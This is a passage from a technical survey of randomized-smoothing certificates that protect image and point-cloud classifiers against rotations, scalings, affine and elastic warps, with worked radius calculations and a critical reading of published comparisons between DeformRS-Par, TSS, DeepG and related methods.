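Uniform noise suits the rotation angle because angles beyond ±180° repeat those within that range. Alfarra and colleagues trained a separate network for each of ten noise widths, $\lambda = 18°, 36°, \dots, 180°$. With $\lambda = 18°$ and the same 97,000 votes, the radius is $18° \times 0.9366 \approx 16.9°$. On a 32 × 32 picture, the displacement field of a 10° rotation already has an $\ell_2$ norm of 73 pixels, so this kind of certificate covers much larger fields than DeformRS-VF can certify.

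At $\lambda = 180°$ the formula understates the guarantee. The noise then covers the full circle evenly, so starting from a different angle gives the same set of rotated copies, and an attacker who controls only the angle can't change the vote. The formula still gives a radius of only about 169° for 97,000 votes, because it must hold for any function with values between 0 and 1, including functions that don't repeat after a full turn.

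As with DeformRS-VF, Alfarra and colleagues trained every base classifier on the kind of warp to be certified. For ImageNet, they fine-tuned an existing 50-layer residual network for 30 epochs on two NVIDIA V100 GPUs.

### Certifying combinations through the affine family

A certificate for rotations and another for translations don't combine into a certificate for pictures that are both rotated and translated. The rotation certificate covers only rotated copies of the original picture, not copies that have also been shifted. The two certificates also apply to different smoothed classifiers, which may give the picture different labels.

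The affine family solves this because any sequence of rotations, scalings, shears and translations is a single affine map. To find out whether a certificate covers a combination, one multiplies the matrices, subtracts the identity matrix, and compares the Euclidean norm of the six resulting numbers with the radius $R$:

$$\sqrt{a^2+b^2+c^2+d^2+e^2+f^2} < R.$$

Alfarra and colleagues report two such certificates, the first for a shear combined with a rotation. Their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.28% at an affine radius of 0.0651.

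A rotation by 2° together with a 2% shear needs just this radius. The rotation matrix has $\cos 2° = 0.99939$ on the diagonal and $\mp\sin 2° = \mp 0.03490$ off it. A shear that pushes rows in the same direction as the rotation has an entry of −0.02 in the upper right corner. Multiplying the two matrices and subtracting the identity gives

$$a = -0.0006,\quad b = -0.0549,\quad c = 0.0349,\quad d = -0.0013,$$

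with $e = f = 0$. The norm is $\sqrt{0.0549^2 + 0.0349^2 + \dots} = 0.0651$. If the shear pushes the other way, it cancels part of the rotation and the norm is only 0.038. The same radius would also cover a rotation of 2.6° without shear, or a translation of one pixel on a CIFAR-10 image.

The second certificate covers rotation, scaling and translation together at a radius of 0.503. Certified accuracy was 79.78% on MNIST and 50.41% on CIFAR-10. For a rotation by $\theta$ and a scaling by $\alpha$, the matrix entries are $a = d = \alpha\cos\theta - 1$ and $c = -b = \alpha\sin\theta$. With $\theta = 10°$ and $\alpha = 1.2$, that makes $a = d = 0.182$ and $c = -b = 0.208$, and the four numbers have a norm of 0.391. This leaves

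$$\sqrt{0.503^2 - 0.391^2} \approx 0.316$$

for the translation, or 4.4 pixels on a digit and 5.1 pixels on a CIFAR-10 image.

On CIFAR-10 this budget covers a 10° rotation, a 20% scaling and a 5-pixel translation at once. Alfarra and colleagues also certified each of these limits separately, with certified accuracies between 88.8% and 91.8%, so certifying the combination lowered certified accuracy by about 40 percentage points. Part of this drop comes from the shape of the certified set, a six-dimensional ball that also contains shears and unequal stretches. The set also depends on the units used for pixel positions. The same noise level applies to the translation $e$, which moves every pixel equally, and to the stretch $a$, which moves pixels at the edge but none at the centre. If positions ran from −14 to 14 instead, equal noise on all six parameters would give a set of a different shape.

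### The cosine family

Affine maps keep straight lines straight, so none of them is an elastic warp. To bend the picture, Alfarra and colleagues build the displacement field with the discrete cosine transform, which writes any grid of numbers as a weighted sum of cosine waves of different frequencies. They keep only the $k \times k$ lowest-frequency waves for the horizontal shifts and do the same for the vertical shifts, which leaves $2k^2$ coefficients as the warp parameters.

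With $k = 2$ there are eight coefficients. For column $i$ and row $j$, both counted from 0, let

$$C(i) = \cos\Big(\frac{\pi(2i+1)}{2W}\Big),$$

which falls from about 1 at the left edge, through 0 in the middle, to about −1 at the right edge. The horizontal shift is then

$$u(i,j) = A_{00} + A_{10}\,C(i) + A_{01}\,C(j) + A_{11}\,C(i)\,C(j),$$

and the vertical shift has the same form with four coefficients of its own. $A_{00}$ translates the picture sideways. A positive $A_{10}$ magnifies it horizontally, most strongly in the middle. $A_{01}$ slides the top and the bottom in opposite directions, like a shear that levels off towards the edges. $A_{11}$ widens one half of the picture and narrows the other.

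A 4 × 4 image is small enough to work out by hand. The values of $C$ are 0.924, 0.383, −0.383 and −0.924. If $A_{11}$ is one pixel and all other coefficients are 0, each shift is the product of a column value and a row value:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 0.85 | 0.35 | −0.35 | −0.85 |
| Row 1 | 0.35 | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.35 |
| Row 2 | −0.35 | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
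| Row 3 | −0.85 | −0.35 | 0.35 | 0.85 |

Pixels in the top rows take their values from points closer to the middle, which stretches the picture. Pixels in the bottom rows take theirs from points further out, which squeezes it, and the outermost pixels there sample beyond the edge and get the fill value. The result looks like a slide projected at an angle. The largest shift is 0.85 pixels and the $\ell_2$ norm is 2 pixels.

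These fields are smooth on larger images. $C$ changes by at most $\pi/W$ between neighbouring pixels, which is 0.11 on a digit. If the coefficients are in pixels and multiply the cosines directly, as in the formula above, then any set of coefficients with a Euclidean norm below 3.1 pixels gives a flow below 1/2 on a digit, so no warp within that radius has folds.

Converting a radius in coefficient space to pixels requires knowing the scale of the coefficients. Alfarra and colleagues' definition of the family specifies the number of coefficients but not their scale. In the direct form, a coefficient norm of one pixel allows the whole picture to move by one pixel. Another common convention scales every basis function to length 1 over the grid, dividing the constant by $W$, the single cosines by $W/\sqrt2$ and the product by $W/2$. The same norm then allows a translation of only $1/28$ of a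 pixel on a digit and $1/224$ on an ImageNet photograph.

Under the length-1 convention, the norm of the coefficients equals the $\ell_2$ norm of the field, so the certificate measures the size of a warp in the same norm as DeformRS-VF. The family contains only translations when $k = 1$ and every field when $k = W$. At $k = W$ the method is identical to DeformRS-VF, because rotating isotropic Gaussian noise does not change its distribution. Intermediate values of $k$ give up some generality for a larger certified radius.

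With eight noise components per digit instead of 1,568, $\sigma$ could be $\sqrt{1568/8} = 14$ times as large without increasing the typical norm of the random field. If the classifier still got 97,000 votes, the certified norm would rise from 2.6 to 36 pixels.

### Parameter noise as correlated noise on the field

A short calculation from Corollary 1 connects these families with the random fields of DeformRS-VF. Translation, scaling, affine and cosine fields are all linear in their parameters $\phi$ (for scaling, the parameter is $\alpha - 1$), so the field, written as a column $\tau$ of $2W^2$ numbers, is $\tau = B\phi$ for some matrix $B$. Each column of $B$ is the field produced by setting one parameter to 1 and the others to 0.

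Adding Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ to $\phi$ adds $B\varepsilon$ to the field, which is Gaussian noise with covariance matrix $\sigma^2 BB^\top$. DeformRS-Par thus also puts random shifts on every pixel, but the shifts are correlated. For translations the correlation is perfect, since all pixels move together. For the cosine family with $k = 2$ in its direct form, the covariance between the horizontal shifts of pixels $(i,j)$ and $(i',j')$ is

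$$\sigma^2\,\big(1 + C(i)\,C(i')\big)\big(1 + C(j)\,C(j')\big).$$

Neighbouring pixels therefore move almost together, while the shifts of diagonally opposite corners are nearly independent. A corner pixel moves about twice as much as a central one.

The corollary certifies the fields $B\xi$ with $\|\xi\|_2 < R$, which fill an ellipsoid inside the span of $B$, the set of all fields that the parameters can produce. In the affine family, setting a translation parameter to 1 produces a field with an $\ell_2$ norm of $W$, and setting any of the other four parameters to 1 produces one with a norm of about $W/\sqrt3$. On CIFAR-10, the affine radius of 0.0651 therefore covers fields with an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 33 pixels in the translation directions and 19 pixels in the other four, compared with the 2-pixel radius that Alfarra and colleagues highlight for DeformRS-VF.

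The ellipsoid lies within the span, so the certificate covers no field outside it, however close. Cosine fields cannot represent a rotation exactly, because its shifts grow in proportion to the distance from the centre and a cosine wave only approximates a straight line. With $k = 2$, the part of a rotation field outside the span of the eight cosine fields has about 12% of the field's norm, which is 6.7 pixels for a 10° rotation of a digit. A cosine certificate of any size therefore excludes the rotation. Adding four columns to $B$ for the linear part of an affine map would bring rotations, scalings and shears into the span, for a total of twelve parameters.

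Rotation is an exception because its displacement field isn't linear in the angle. The field for 20° isn't twice the field for 10°, so the rotation fields form a curve in the space of fields, and the certified set is a piece of that curve.

Gaussian noise with an invertible covariance matrix $K$ varies in every direction, so it doesn't leave these gaps. It can be written as $K^{1/2}z$, where $z$ has independent standard components. The entries of $z$ are then the parameters, with $B = K^{1/2}$ and $\sigma = 1$. A field $\tau$ corresponds to the parameter change $K^{-1/2}\tau$, which statisticians call whitening, and Corollary 1 gives the ellipsoid certificate for blurred noise from the previous section.

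$K$ can also be a mixture, such as $\sigma^2BB^\top + \eta^2 I$, which combines a strong random warp from a chosen family with weak independent jitter of size $\eta$. Take random translations of 1.4 pixels per component on a digit, plus jitter of 0.2 pixels. With 97,000 votes, the right-hand side of the ellipsoid certificate is 1.856. For a field made up of a translation by $t$ pixels and a remainder $r$ whose shifts average to zero, the condition is very nearly

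$$\Big(\frac{t}{1.4}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{\|r\|_2}{0.2}\Big)^2 < 1.856^2.$$

The certificate would cover pure translations of up to 2.6 pixels, as before. It would also cover a translation of 1.8 pixels with any remainder of norm up to 0.26 pixels, whereas noise on the translations alone allows no remainder. A quarter of a pixel spread over the whole image is still very little, and covering larger elastic warps would require including them in $B$.

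### Point clouds

*3DeformRS* (Pérez, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to point clouds, which are lists of positions in space such as a laser scanner produces. Warping a point cloud requires no interpolation because each point takes its new coordinates, whereas a warped pixel can land between grid points. Most networks for point clouds read only the coordinates, so the smoothed classifier is the average of $f(p + v_{\phi+\varepsilon})$. If every point gets its own independent noise, this is the classifier of Cohen and colleagues with coordinates in place of pixel values.

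Besides rotations, translations, shears and affine maps (which have twelve parameters in three dimensions), Pérez and colleagues certify two nonlinear warps. Twisting turns each horizontal slice of the object about the vertical axis by an angle that grows with its height $z$. Tapering widens one end and narrows the other by adding $szx$ to the $x$ coordinate of each point and $szy$ to its $y$ coordinate, where the strength $s = \tfrac12 a^2 + b$ combines the warp's two parameters. A certified radius $R$ below 1 covers exactly the tapers with $s$ between $-R$ and $R$, the same range as varying $b$ alone.

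Some warps have radii that are harder to interpret. Pérez Santamaría, who published the code for *3DeformRS*, included squeezing and stretching as options but warns that their certified radii have no well-defined interpretation. The paper omits them for this reason.

Pérez and colleagues tested four networks on ModelNet40, a set of 12,311 computer-made 3D models in 40 classes. They measured the average certified radius, which counts misclassified objects as zero. For the network PointNet++, it was 1.45 radians for rotations about the vertical axis, 0.34 for rotations about two axes and 0.25 for rotations about all three. They conclude that complex deformations are harder to certify. The rotation results are good evidence for this, but the radii for shearing, tapering and affine maps are in different units and don't allow a ranking. Adding noise to each point separately gave average radii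 of only 0.07 to 0.10, and Pérez and colleagues restrict its use to imperceptible changes, as Alfarra and colleagues do for DeformRS-VF.

*3DeformRS* also compares its method with 3DCertify, which bounds a network's outputs mathematically instead of sampling them. On clouds of 1,024 points, 3DCertify certified 37.1% of the correctly classified objects against rotations of 3° about the vertical axis, and *3DeformRS* certified 100%. With 64 points, 3DCertify certified 93.5% and *3DeformRS* certified 97.8%. On the same processor, 3DCertify needed about 13,000 seconds for a 1° rotation and 89,000 seconds for 10°, while *3DeformRS* needed about 40 seconds per noise level at any angle.

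The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of smoothing. 3DCertify proves a property of the original network with certainty, while the smoothing certificate applies to the smoothed classifier's vote and has a small chance of error. Pérez and colleagues also tried up to 18 noise levels and kept the largest radius for each object. Each noise level defines a different smoothed classifier, so a system that fixes one level in advance could certify fewer objects. Even so, the share of objects that 3DCertify certified fell steeply from 97.5% at 16 points as the clouds grew, and the smoothing method showed no such decline.

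## Whether the certificate covers an image that arrives already warped

Theorem 1 and Corollary 1 compare two votes over random warps of the same original picture, one with the warps centered on the untouched picture and the other with them centered on the attacker's warp. This matches a parameter attacker, who chooses the warp parameters and leaves the warping to the system. An image attacker warps the picture and submits the result. ADef and the attack by Xiao and colleagues are image attacks because both output a finished picture. In that case the system never sees the original and can only apply its random warps to the already warped picture, and neither result covers that vote.

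Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge this in their appendix and call their guarantee "a more relaxed version of certification" than guarantees for perturbed inputs. They argue that it still matters when adversaries can access the parameters of a simulator or generative model, and they cite earlier attacks on simulators and on face pose in recognition systems.

The argument works only when the defender controls the renderer at the time of classification. Suppose an adversary sets the pose of a head and a renderer draws the face. The defender can add noise to the pose, draw many faces and take a majority vote over the classifier's predictions. The corollary applies because no step resamples a finished picture. But if a camera photographs a creased poster, the crease is there before the picture is taken, and the system has no parameter to which it could add noise.

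### The second warp

Treat the picture for now as a continuous function, so that interpolation plays no role. An image attacker who uses the field $\psi$ submits

$$x'(q) = x\big(q+\psi(q)\big).$$

The smoothed classifier draws a random field $\varepsilon$ and reads the submitted picture at $q+\varepsilon(q)$, which gives

$$x'\big(q+\varepsilon(q)\big) = x\big(q+\varepsilon(q)+\psi(q+\varepsilon(q))\big).$$

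The certificate concerns $x\big(q+\psi(q)+\varepsilon(q)\big)$ instead. The two reading positions differ by the residue

$$r(q) = \psi\big(q+\varepsilon(q)\big)-\psi(q).$$

It arises because the attacker's shift applies at the randomly displaced position and no longer at the pixel itself.

Real pictures add two more differences. First, the received picture is interpolated twice. Suppose a row of black pixels (0) contains a single white one (1), and the attacker shifts it by half a pixel, leaving two neighbouring pixels at 0.5. If the noise happens to shift the row back by half a pixel, it becomes 0.25, 0.5, 0.25. Under the certificate's assumption of zero total shift, the white pixel would be intact. Second, anything the attacker pushes past the borders is lost, while the certificate's warps can still sample it from the original.

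*Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) explains that a certificate for the received picture also covers the original when the attack is additive pixel noise. If an attacker adds a pattern of norm below $R$ and the system certifies the received picture with radius $R$, the certified ball contains the original, so both pictures get the same class. This fails for rotations. A certificate for all rotations of the received picture by up to 10° doesn't cover the original, because rotating the received picture back does not restore it exactly.

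### Translations, rotations, scalings and affine maps

The size of the residue depends on the warp family. In the table, the attacker's parameters come first and the noise second. For affine maps, $M$ and $N$ are the 2 × 2 matrices of the linear parts, and $m$ and $n$ are the translations.

| Family | Combination in the certificate | Combination on a received image |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | $m+n$ | $m+n$ |
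| Rotation | $\theta+\varepsilon$ | $\theta+\varepsilon$ |
| Scaling | $\alpha+\beta-1$ | $\alpha\beta$ |
| Affine, linear part | $M+N$ | $M+N+MN$ |
| Affine, translation | $m+n$ | $m+n+Mn$ |
| General field | $\psi(q)+\varepsilon(q)$ | $\psi(q+\varepsilon(q))+\varepsilon(q)$ |

Translations leave no residue, because the attacker's shift is the same everywhere. Interpolation and borders can still cause errors, but a suitable definition of translation can avoid both. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) rounds every random shift to whole pixels and fills the gap at the border by reflecting the picture, so that two translations combine exactly.

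Rotation angles also add when one rotation follows another. A rotation moves the image's corners out of the frame, so both Fischer and colleagues and Li and colleagues black out everything outside a centred circle. The remaining error comes from interpolating twice.

Scale factors multiply. An attacker's factor of 1.2 followed by a random factor of 1.1 gives 1.32, while the certificate assumes 1.3. The logarithm is the natural parameter here, because $\log 1.2 + \log 1.1 = \log 1.32$, and noise on the logarithm makes the two votes agree whatever its distribution. Alfarra and colleagues put uniform noise on the factor itself. That turns out to give the same limits. Random factors between $1-\lambda$ and $1+\lambda$ become factors between $\alpha(1-\lambda)$ and $\alpha(1+\lambda)$ on the received picture. For $\alpha>1$ the two ranges share a stretch of length $(1+\lambda)-\alpha(1-\lambda)$,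 and the winning class fails on at most a length $2\lambda(1-p_A)$ of it. It keeps its majority if what is left exceeds half of the new range, $\alpha\lambda$, which simplifies to

$$\alpha < 1+\lambda(2p_A-1).$$

With $p_B = 1-p_A$ this is the limit in Corollary 1, and the same calculation works for $\alpha<1$. The borders are a bigger problem for scaling. An attacker who magnifies a CIFAR-10 photograph with $\alpha = 0.8$ cuts 3.2 pixels off every side, and no later warp can restore them.

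Composing affine maps leaves the product terms $MN$ and $Mn$. If the attacker rotates the image by 10°, $M$ shortens every vector to 0.174 times its length. For a random translation $n$ of 3.2 pixels, which is typical for CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.2$, $Mn$ alone then leaves a residue of 0.56 pixels.

### Elastic fields

For an elastic field the flow bound limits the residue. If the field has flow $\gamma$ and varies linearly between neighbouring pixels, then moving the reading position by $(\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2)$ changes each component of $\psi$ by at most

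$$\gamma\,\big(|\varepsilon_1|+|\varepsilon_2|\big).$$

The smooth bulge from the DeformRS-VF example had a largest shift of 0.56 pixels and a flow of 0.16. With noise of 1.4 pixels in each direction, the bound on the residue is 0.45 pixels. At the centre of the bulge, the residue is 0.22 pixels because the shift at the displaced position is only 0.34 pixels. The residue therefore removes almost 40% of the attacker's shift at that pixel.

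In the cosine family the residue also leaves the family. Suppose the attacker's horizontal shift is $A\cos t$ and the random one is $B\cos t$, where $t$ runs from 0 to $\pi$ across the picture. To first order the residue is

$$-\frac{\pi AB}{2W}\sin 2t.$$

This wave has twice the frequency, and the eight cosine fields with $k=2$ cannot reproduce it. It reaches half a pixel on a digit when $A = B = 3$ pixels.

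Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it with parameter $\alpha$ and then with $\beta$ equals applying it once with a parameter $\gamma_\alpha(\beta)$, where $\gamma_\alpha$ is smooth and one-to-one. Gaussian blur is an example, since the squared widths add. Rotations, scalings and invertible affine maps would qualify if they didn't need interpolation. The cosine family would not qualify even on a continuous image.

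Some elastic families are resolvable, though. Choose any smooth increasing function $F$ of the horizontal position $u$ and let the warp with strength $s$ read from

$$T_s(u) = F^{-1}\big(F(u)+s\big).$$

Two such warps in a row have strength $s+s'$, because $F$ and $F^{-1}$ cancel in between. Scaling is the case $F = \log$ on each side of the centre. The choice $F = \operatorname{artanh}$ gives

$$T_s(u) = \frac{u+\tanh s}{1+u\tanh s},$$

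which keeps both edges of the picture in place, so nothing leaves the frame. At $s = 0.1$ the centre of a CIFAR-10 photograph reads from 1.6 pixels to the side, and the picture shrinks by about a fifth at one edge and grows by about a fifth at the other. A warp of the same kind for vertical positions can be added without breaking the additivity. Smoothing over these two strengths would give a certificate against an image attacker who is limited to the same two strengths, up to the interpolation error. But this is a very narrow family. Once the horizontal shift also depends on the vertical position, as in most elastic warps, the order of the warps usually matters and the strengths no longer add.

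### Why a small residue is not yet a certificate

The theorem covers a vote in which every random field has the same fixed $\psi$ added to it. When the image arrives already warped, the residue changes with every noise draw, so each random field has a different addition and no single field can replace them all. Bounding the residue and adding the bound to the norm of $\psi$ therefore doesn't certify the image, even if the total stays below the certified radius. Even a tiny residue may matter, because the theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, which may react to tiny differences.

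The question is whether the total fields follow the same distribution in both votes. For affine noise the answer can be worked out. Write the six noise values as a 2 × 3 table $(N\;\,n)$. On a received picture, the combined parameters are

$$(M\;\,m) + (I+M)(N\;\,n).$$

If the attacker has rotated and shifted the picture, $I+M$ is a rotation matrix. Multiplying independent Gaussian columns by a rotation matrix does not change their distribution, so the two votes agree exactly, even though a single draw can leave a residue of half a pixel. The affine certificate of Alfarra and colleagues therefore also covers these received pictures, apart from interpolation and borders. The same holds for independent jitter on every pixel.

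If the attacker instead stretches the picture by a factor of 1.2, all noise values become 1.2 times as large, and the theorem doesn't cover wider noise. A worst-case base classifier could detect the change from the sum of the squared noise values. The stretch raises the average of this sum by 0.8 standard deviations for the six values of the affine family, and by 12 for the 1,568 values that DeformRS-VF uses on a digit. (DeformRS-VF could not certify so large a warp anyway.) The certificate is therefore easier to repair when the noise has few dimensions. Elastic warps stretch some parts of the picture and squeeze others, so the noise widens or narrows from patch to patch.

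Li and colleagues prove a theorem that could help extend the certificate to an image that arrives already warped. Given the winning class's share of the votes under one noise distribution, the theorem gives a lower bound on its share under any other. They use it for attacks on brightness and contrast, where a change of contrast rescales the noise on the brightness. Applying it to an elastic family would first require the distribution of the combined warp, which for cosine fields lies outside the family.

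### Absorbing the error with pixel noise

Fischer and colleagues handle rotations of a received picture by smoothing twice. The outer vote is over random rotations of the picture. The inner vote classifies each rotated copy using versions with added pixel noise, and its result provably stays the same if the pixels change by a distance of up to $E$. Rotating a picture by $\gamma$ and then by $\beta$ can give different pixels from rotating it once by $\beta+\gamma$. If $E$ is at least the distance between the two results, the inner vote returns the same class for both, and the rotation certificate applies as if the picture had been interpolated only once.

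Since $E$ has to hold for all of the attacker's angles, Fischer and colleagues allow it to fail for a small share $\rho$ of the random rotations. They subtract $\rho$ from $p_A$ and add it to $p_B$ before computing the radius. They offer three versions of the method, which differ in how much they prove about $E$.

BaseSPT ignores the interpolation error and is only a heuristic. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network correctly classified 91% of the test images, but only 26% when an attacker tried 100 random rotations of up to 30° on each image and kept the most damaging one. With a vote over random rotations, the same network correctly classified 85% of the attacked images. Interpolating twice therefore does little harm to this defence in practice, although the experiment doesn't show how the defence would perform against a more sophisticated attack.

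DistSPT estimates $E$ from data. On CIFAR-10, after the pictures were blurred and their corners blacked out to reduce the error, a value of 0.55 was large enough for at least 99% of them. The method certified 30% of the test pictures against rotations of 10° and 25% against rotations of 30°. These percentages are low mainly because the base classifier had to learn to tolerate pixel noise, and it classified only 56% of clean pictures correctly. The nested votes are also slow. With 200 rotations and 15,000 noisy copies of each, certifying one picture took at least 3 million passes through the network and about 350 seconds.

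IndivSPT bounds the interpolation error using only the received picture. For every pixel, it computes an interval that contains the brightness in any original that could have produced that picture, and it derives the bound from these intervals. In a worked example, Fischer and colleagues narrow one pixel to between 0.73 and 1. On MNIST digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 10°, the classifier was right 82% of the time, and for 81% it could prove that the original had the same class. IndivSPT is the only one of the three versions that gives a guarantee for a single received picture without relying on the picture resembling the training data.

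Fischer and colleagues require that applying two transformations in turn give nearly the same result as applying one transformation with the summed parameters, and they note that even combinations of rotation and translation often fail this. For an elastic family, $E$ would have to cover the residue as well as the interpolation error. Suppose 200 pixels of a digit lie on sharp edges and the residue at each is 0.2 pixels. Each of these pixels then changes by up to 0.2 in brightness, so the two pictures can be up to $0.2\sqrt{200} \approx 2.8$ apart, about six times the value of 0.45 that sufficed for rotated digits. Since pixel smoothing with 100,000 samples can't certify a radius larger than 3.8 times its noise level, the inner vote would need a noise level of at least 0.74 to cover that distance, compared with the 0.25 that DistSPT used on MNIST.

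IndivSPT also gets slower as the attack gains parameters, because it must split the attacker's parameter range into small boxes. Bounding the error took 0.26 seconds per digit for rotations, which have one parameter, and 14 seconds for translations, which have two. Fischer and colleagues attribute the increase to being able to rule out fewer possible originals. Bounding the error for eight cosine coefficients would take much longer.

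### Covering the attacker's range with samples

Li and colleagues avoid warping the image a second time. For rotations, their smoothed classifier adds only pixel noise to the received image, as Cohen and colleagues' does. They certify a range of rotation angles for a given original image.

1. Rotate the original by $N$ evenly spaced angles from the range.
2. At each angle, let the base classifier vote under pixel noise and compute the pixel-noise radius. Let $R$ be the smallest of these radii.
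3. Bound the pixel distance from any rotated picture in the range to the nearest of the $N$ sampled ones. Let $M$ be this bound.
4. If the same correct class wins at every sampled angle and $M < R$, every rotation in the range gets that class.

The third step has to cover infinitely many angles. Li and colleagues measure the distance at 200 intermediate angles in each gap and combine this with a limit on how fast the distance can change between them. They calculate this limit from each pixel's distance to the centre and the brightness differences along its path. With 556 angles on CIFAR-10, this took under 2 seconds per image on ten processes. The voting uses up to 10,000 noisy copies at every angle but stops as soon as the result is clear.

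"Transformation-Specific Smoothing for Robustness Certification" calls rotations and scalings differentially resolvable because a change of angle can be written as a change of pixel values, and adding pixel values is resolvable. On CIFAR-10, the paper certified 70.6% of test images against rotations of up to 10° and 63.6% against rotations of up to 30°. Its strongest attack on the same classifier left 76.4% of images correctly classified at 10°. The true share of images classified correctly under every rotation up to 10° is therefore between 70.6% and 76.4%, so the certificate understates it by at most 6 percentage points.

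The procedure needs the original image. It measures the share of test images on which no rotation in the range can fool the classifier, and one can expect a similar share among new images of the same kind. But as Fischer and colleagues point out, someone who receives a new image can't use the procedure to determine whether the classifier is robust on that particular image.

The method does not require the warps to add up, so it could certify an elastic family with one parameter if somebody worked out how fast the pixels change. The difficulty is the number of samples. In the earlier example of a digit with 200 pixels on sharp edges and a pixel-noise radius of 0.5, two warps may be too far apart if their shifts on the edges differ by more than $0.5/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.035$ pixels. Covering strengths from −1 to 1 pixel then takes about 29 samples for one parameter and 841 for two. For the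 eight coefficients of the smallest cosine family it takes about 500 billion, even ignoring that errors in several coefficients add up.

Pixel noise also lets a certificate cover small pixel changes. Li and colleagues use this to allow for an attacker who doesn't perform the warp exactly as specified, certifying rotations combined with a brightness change and any pixel change of norm up to 0.05. On CIFAR-10 this lowered certified accuracy at 10° to 64.2%. A norm of 0.05 is too small to cover a different interpolation rule. The same construction would work with a larger norm, but accuracy would fall further.

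### Replacing the warp with a network

Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a neural network to imitate the transformation, which need not have a formula. The imitation has the form

$$\tau(\theta,x) = H\big(F_1(\theta)+F_2(x)\big),$$

where $F_1$ encodes the parameters, $F_2$ encodes the picture, and $H$ turns the sum back into a picture. The method adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma_1$ to the parameters, and noise of standard deviation $\sigma_2$ to the sum inside the network. With $F_1(\theta) = A_1\theta+b_1$, the certified radius is

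$$R = \frac{1}{2M^*}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),\qquad M^* = \max_{\xi}\sqrt{\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2}+\frac{\rho(\xi)^2}{\sigma_2^2}}.$$

Here $\rho(\xi)$ is the norm of the difference between $A_1$ and the rate at which the encoding of the already transformed picture changes with the attacker's parameter $\xi$. It corresponds to the residue in the earlier derivation. If the attacker's transformation only added something to the encoding, $\rho$ would be 0 and the radius would be the usual one with noise level $\sigma_1$. A residue shortens the radius, and stronger internal noise compensates for this. For example, with $\sigma_1 = 0.5$, $\sigma_2 = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.2$, the radius is about 71% of its value without a residue.

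This approach looks the most suitable of the three for elastic warps because it handles transformations that don't compose within their family. Hao and colleagues use it to certify classifiers against several kinds of blur and pixelation, reaching 39.7% of CIFAR-10 images for rotational blur and 45.3% for pixelation, but their main results include no elastic warps. For rotations of 10° they reach 65.6%, five points less than Li and colleagues.

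Two conditions need checking before one could trust an elastic certificate of this kind. First, the computed $M^*$ must be the true maximum over all of the attacker's parameters, because a numerical search that misses the maximum would overstate the radius. Second, the imitation must be accurate. If it is always within a distance $\epsilon$ of the real transformation, the radius for the real one is at least $R(1-A\epsilon)$, where the constant $A$ depends on the imitating network. This requires a bound on the error for every parameter value the attacker may choose, which a test on sampled values can't guarantee. Fine detail may also be hard to imitate, because the network has to redraw the whole picture, while a warp only resamples it.

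### Reading the published comparison

A certified radius applies to the quantity that received the noise. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, show how easily comparisons go wrong when authors don't state that quantity. They added the same noise to spoken keywords and to environmental sounds and got a median radius of 0.008 on both, but relative to the strength of the recordings, the certified change was 7 decibels smaller for the environmental sounds. For the environmental sounds, adding noise to the spectral features gave a certified accuracy of 68.42%, compared with 65.53% for adding it to the waveform, but the guarantee for the features doesn't carry over to the sounds themselves. They recommend stating the certified object, where the noise enters and any processing after it. For warps, this includes whether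 the certificate covers the original image or the received one.

Alfarra and colleagues compare DeformRS-Par with TSS, the method of Li and colleagues, in the following figures, which are certified accuracies in percent.

| Dataset and warp | DeformRS-Par | TSS |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 91.82 | 63.80 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling up to 20% | 90.30 | 58.40 |
| CIFAR-10, translation up to 5 pixels | 88.80 | 84.80 |
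| ImageNet, rotation up to 10° | 39.00 | 33.00 |
| ImageNet, scaling up to 15% | 42.80 | 31.00 |
| ImageNet, translation up to 5 pixels | 48.20 | 63.30 |

The comparison also includes DeepG, a verifier that Balunović and colleagues published in 2019, which bounds the outputs of an ordinary network under all rotations in a range. Alfarra and colleagues list DeepG at 87.80% for both 30° rotations on MNIST and 10° rotations on CIFAR-10, and they claim that DeformRS-Par leads it by 4 points on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 entry is very probably a copying error. Fischer and colleagues report 87.01% for DeepG on MNIST and 62.51% on CIFAR-10, and Li and colleagues and Hao and colleagues also give 62.5% for CIFAR-10. With that figure, DeformRS-Par leads DeepG by 29 points on CIFAR-10.

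The 63.80% figure for TSS is also lower than the 70.6% in the conference version of the TSS paper. Alfarra and colleagues cite an earlier preprint. Using the conference figure reduces DeformRS-Par's lead at 10° from 28 to 21 points. At 30°, DeformRS-Par certifies 88.75% with its best noise level and TSS certifies 63.6%, a lead of 25 points.

These leads are large, but the guarantees differ. Li and colleagues prove that a picture rotated before it reaches the classifier gets the right class. DeformRS-Par guarantees that a vote over rotations of the original picture keeps the same winner. Alfarra and colleagues write that TSS, DeepG and the method of Fischer and colleagues are not directly comparable with theirs. Among the competitors, only Semantify-NN, a verifier for ordinary networks, has the same threat model. They list it at 21.80% for 10° rotations on CIFAR-10.

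Translations help to separate the effect of the stronger guarantee from other differences. For translations, both methods vote over randomly shifted copies without adding pixel noise, and their CIFAR-10 results are only 4 points apart. For rotations and scalings, Li and colleagues need pixel noise to cover an image attacker, and the gap is 21 points or more. This suggests that the pixel noise accounts for most of the difference, although the two groups also trained their networks differently. Li and colleagues test on 500 pictures, so their percentages have a standard error of about 2 points. Alfarra and colleagues report the best of several noise levels for each entry, so their entries come from different networks.

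The order reverses for translations on ImageNet, for a reason unrelated to the guarantee. The DeformRS-Par classifier was right on only about 52% of ImageNet pictures even without an attack, which Alfarra and colleagues attribute to suboptimal training.

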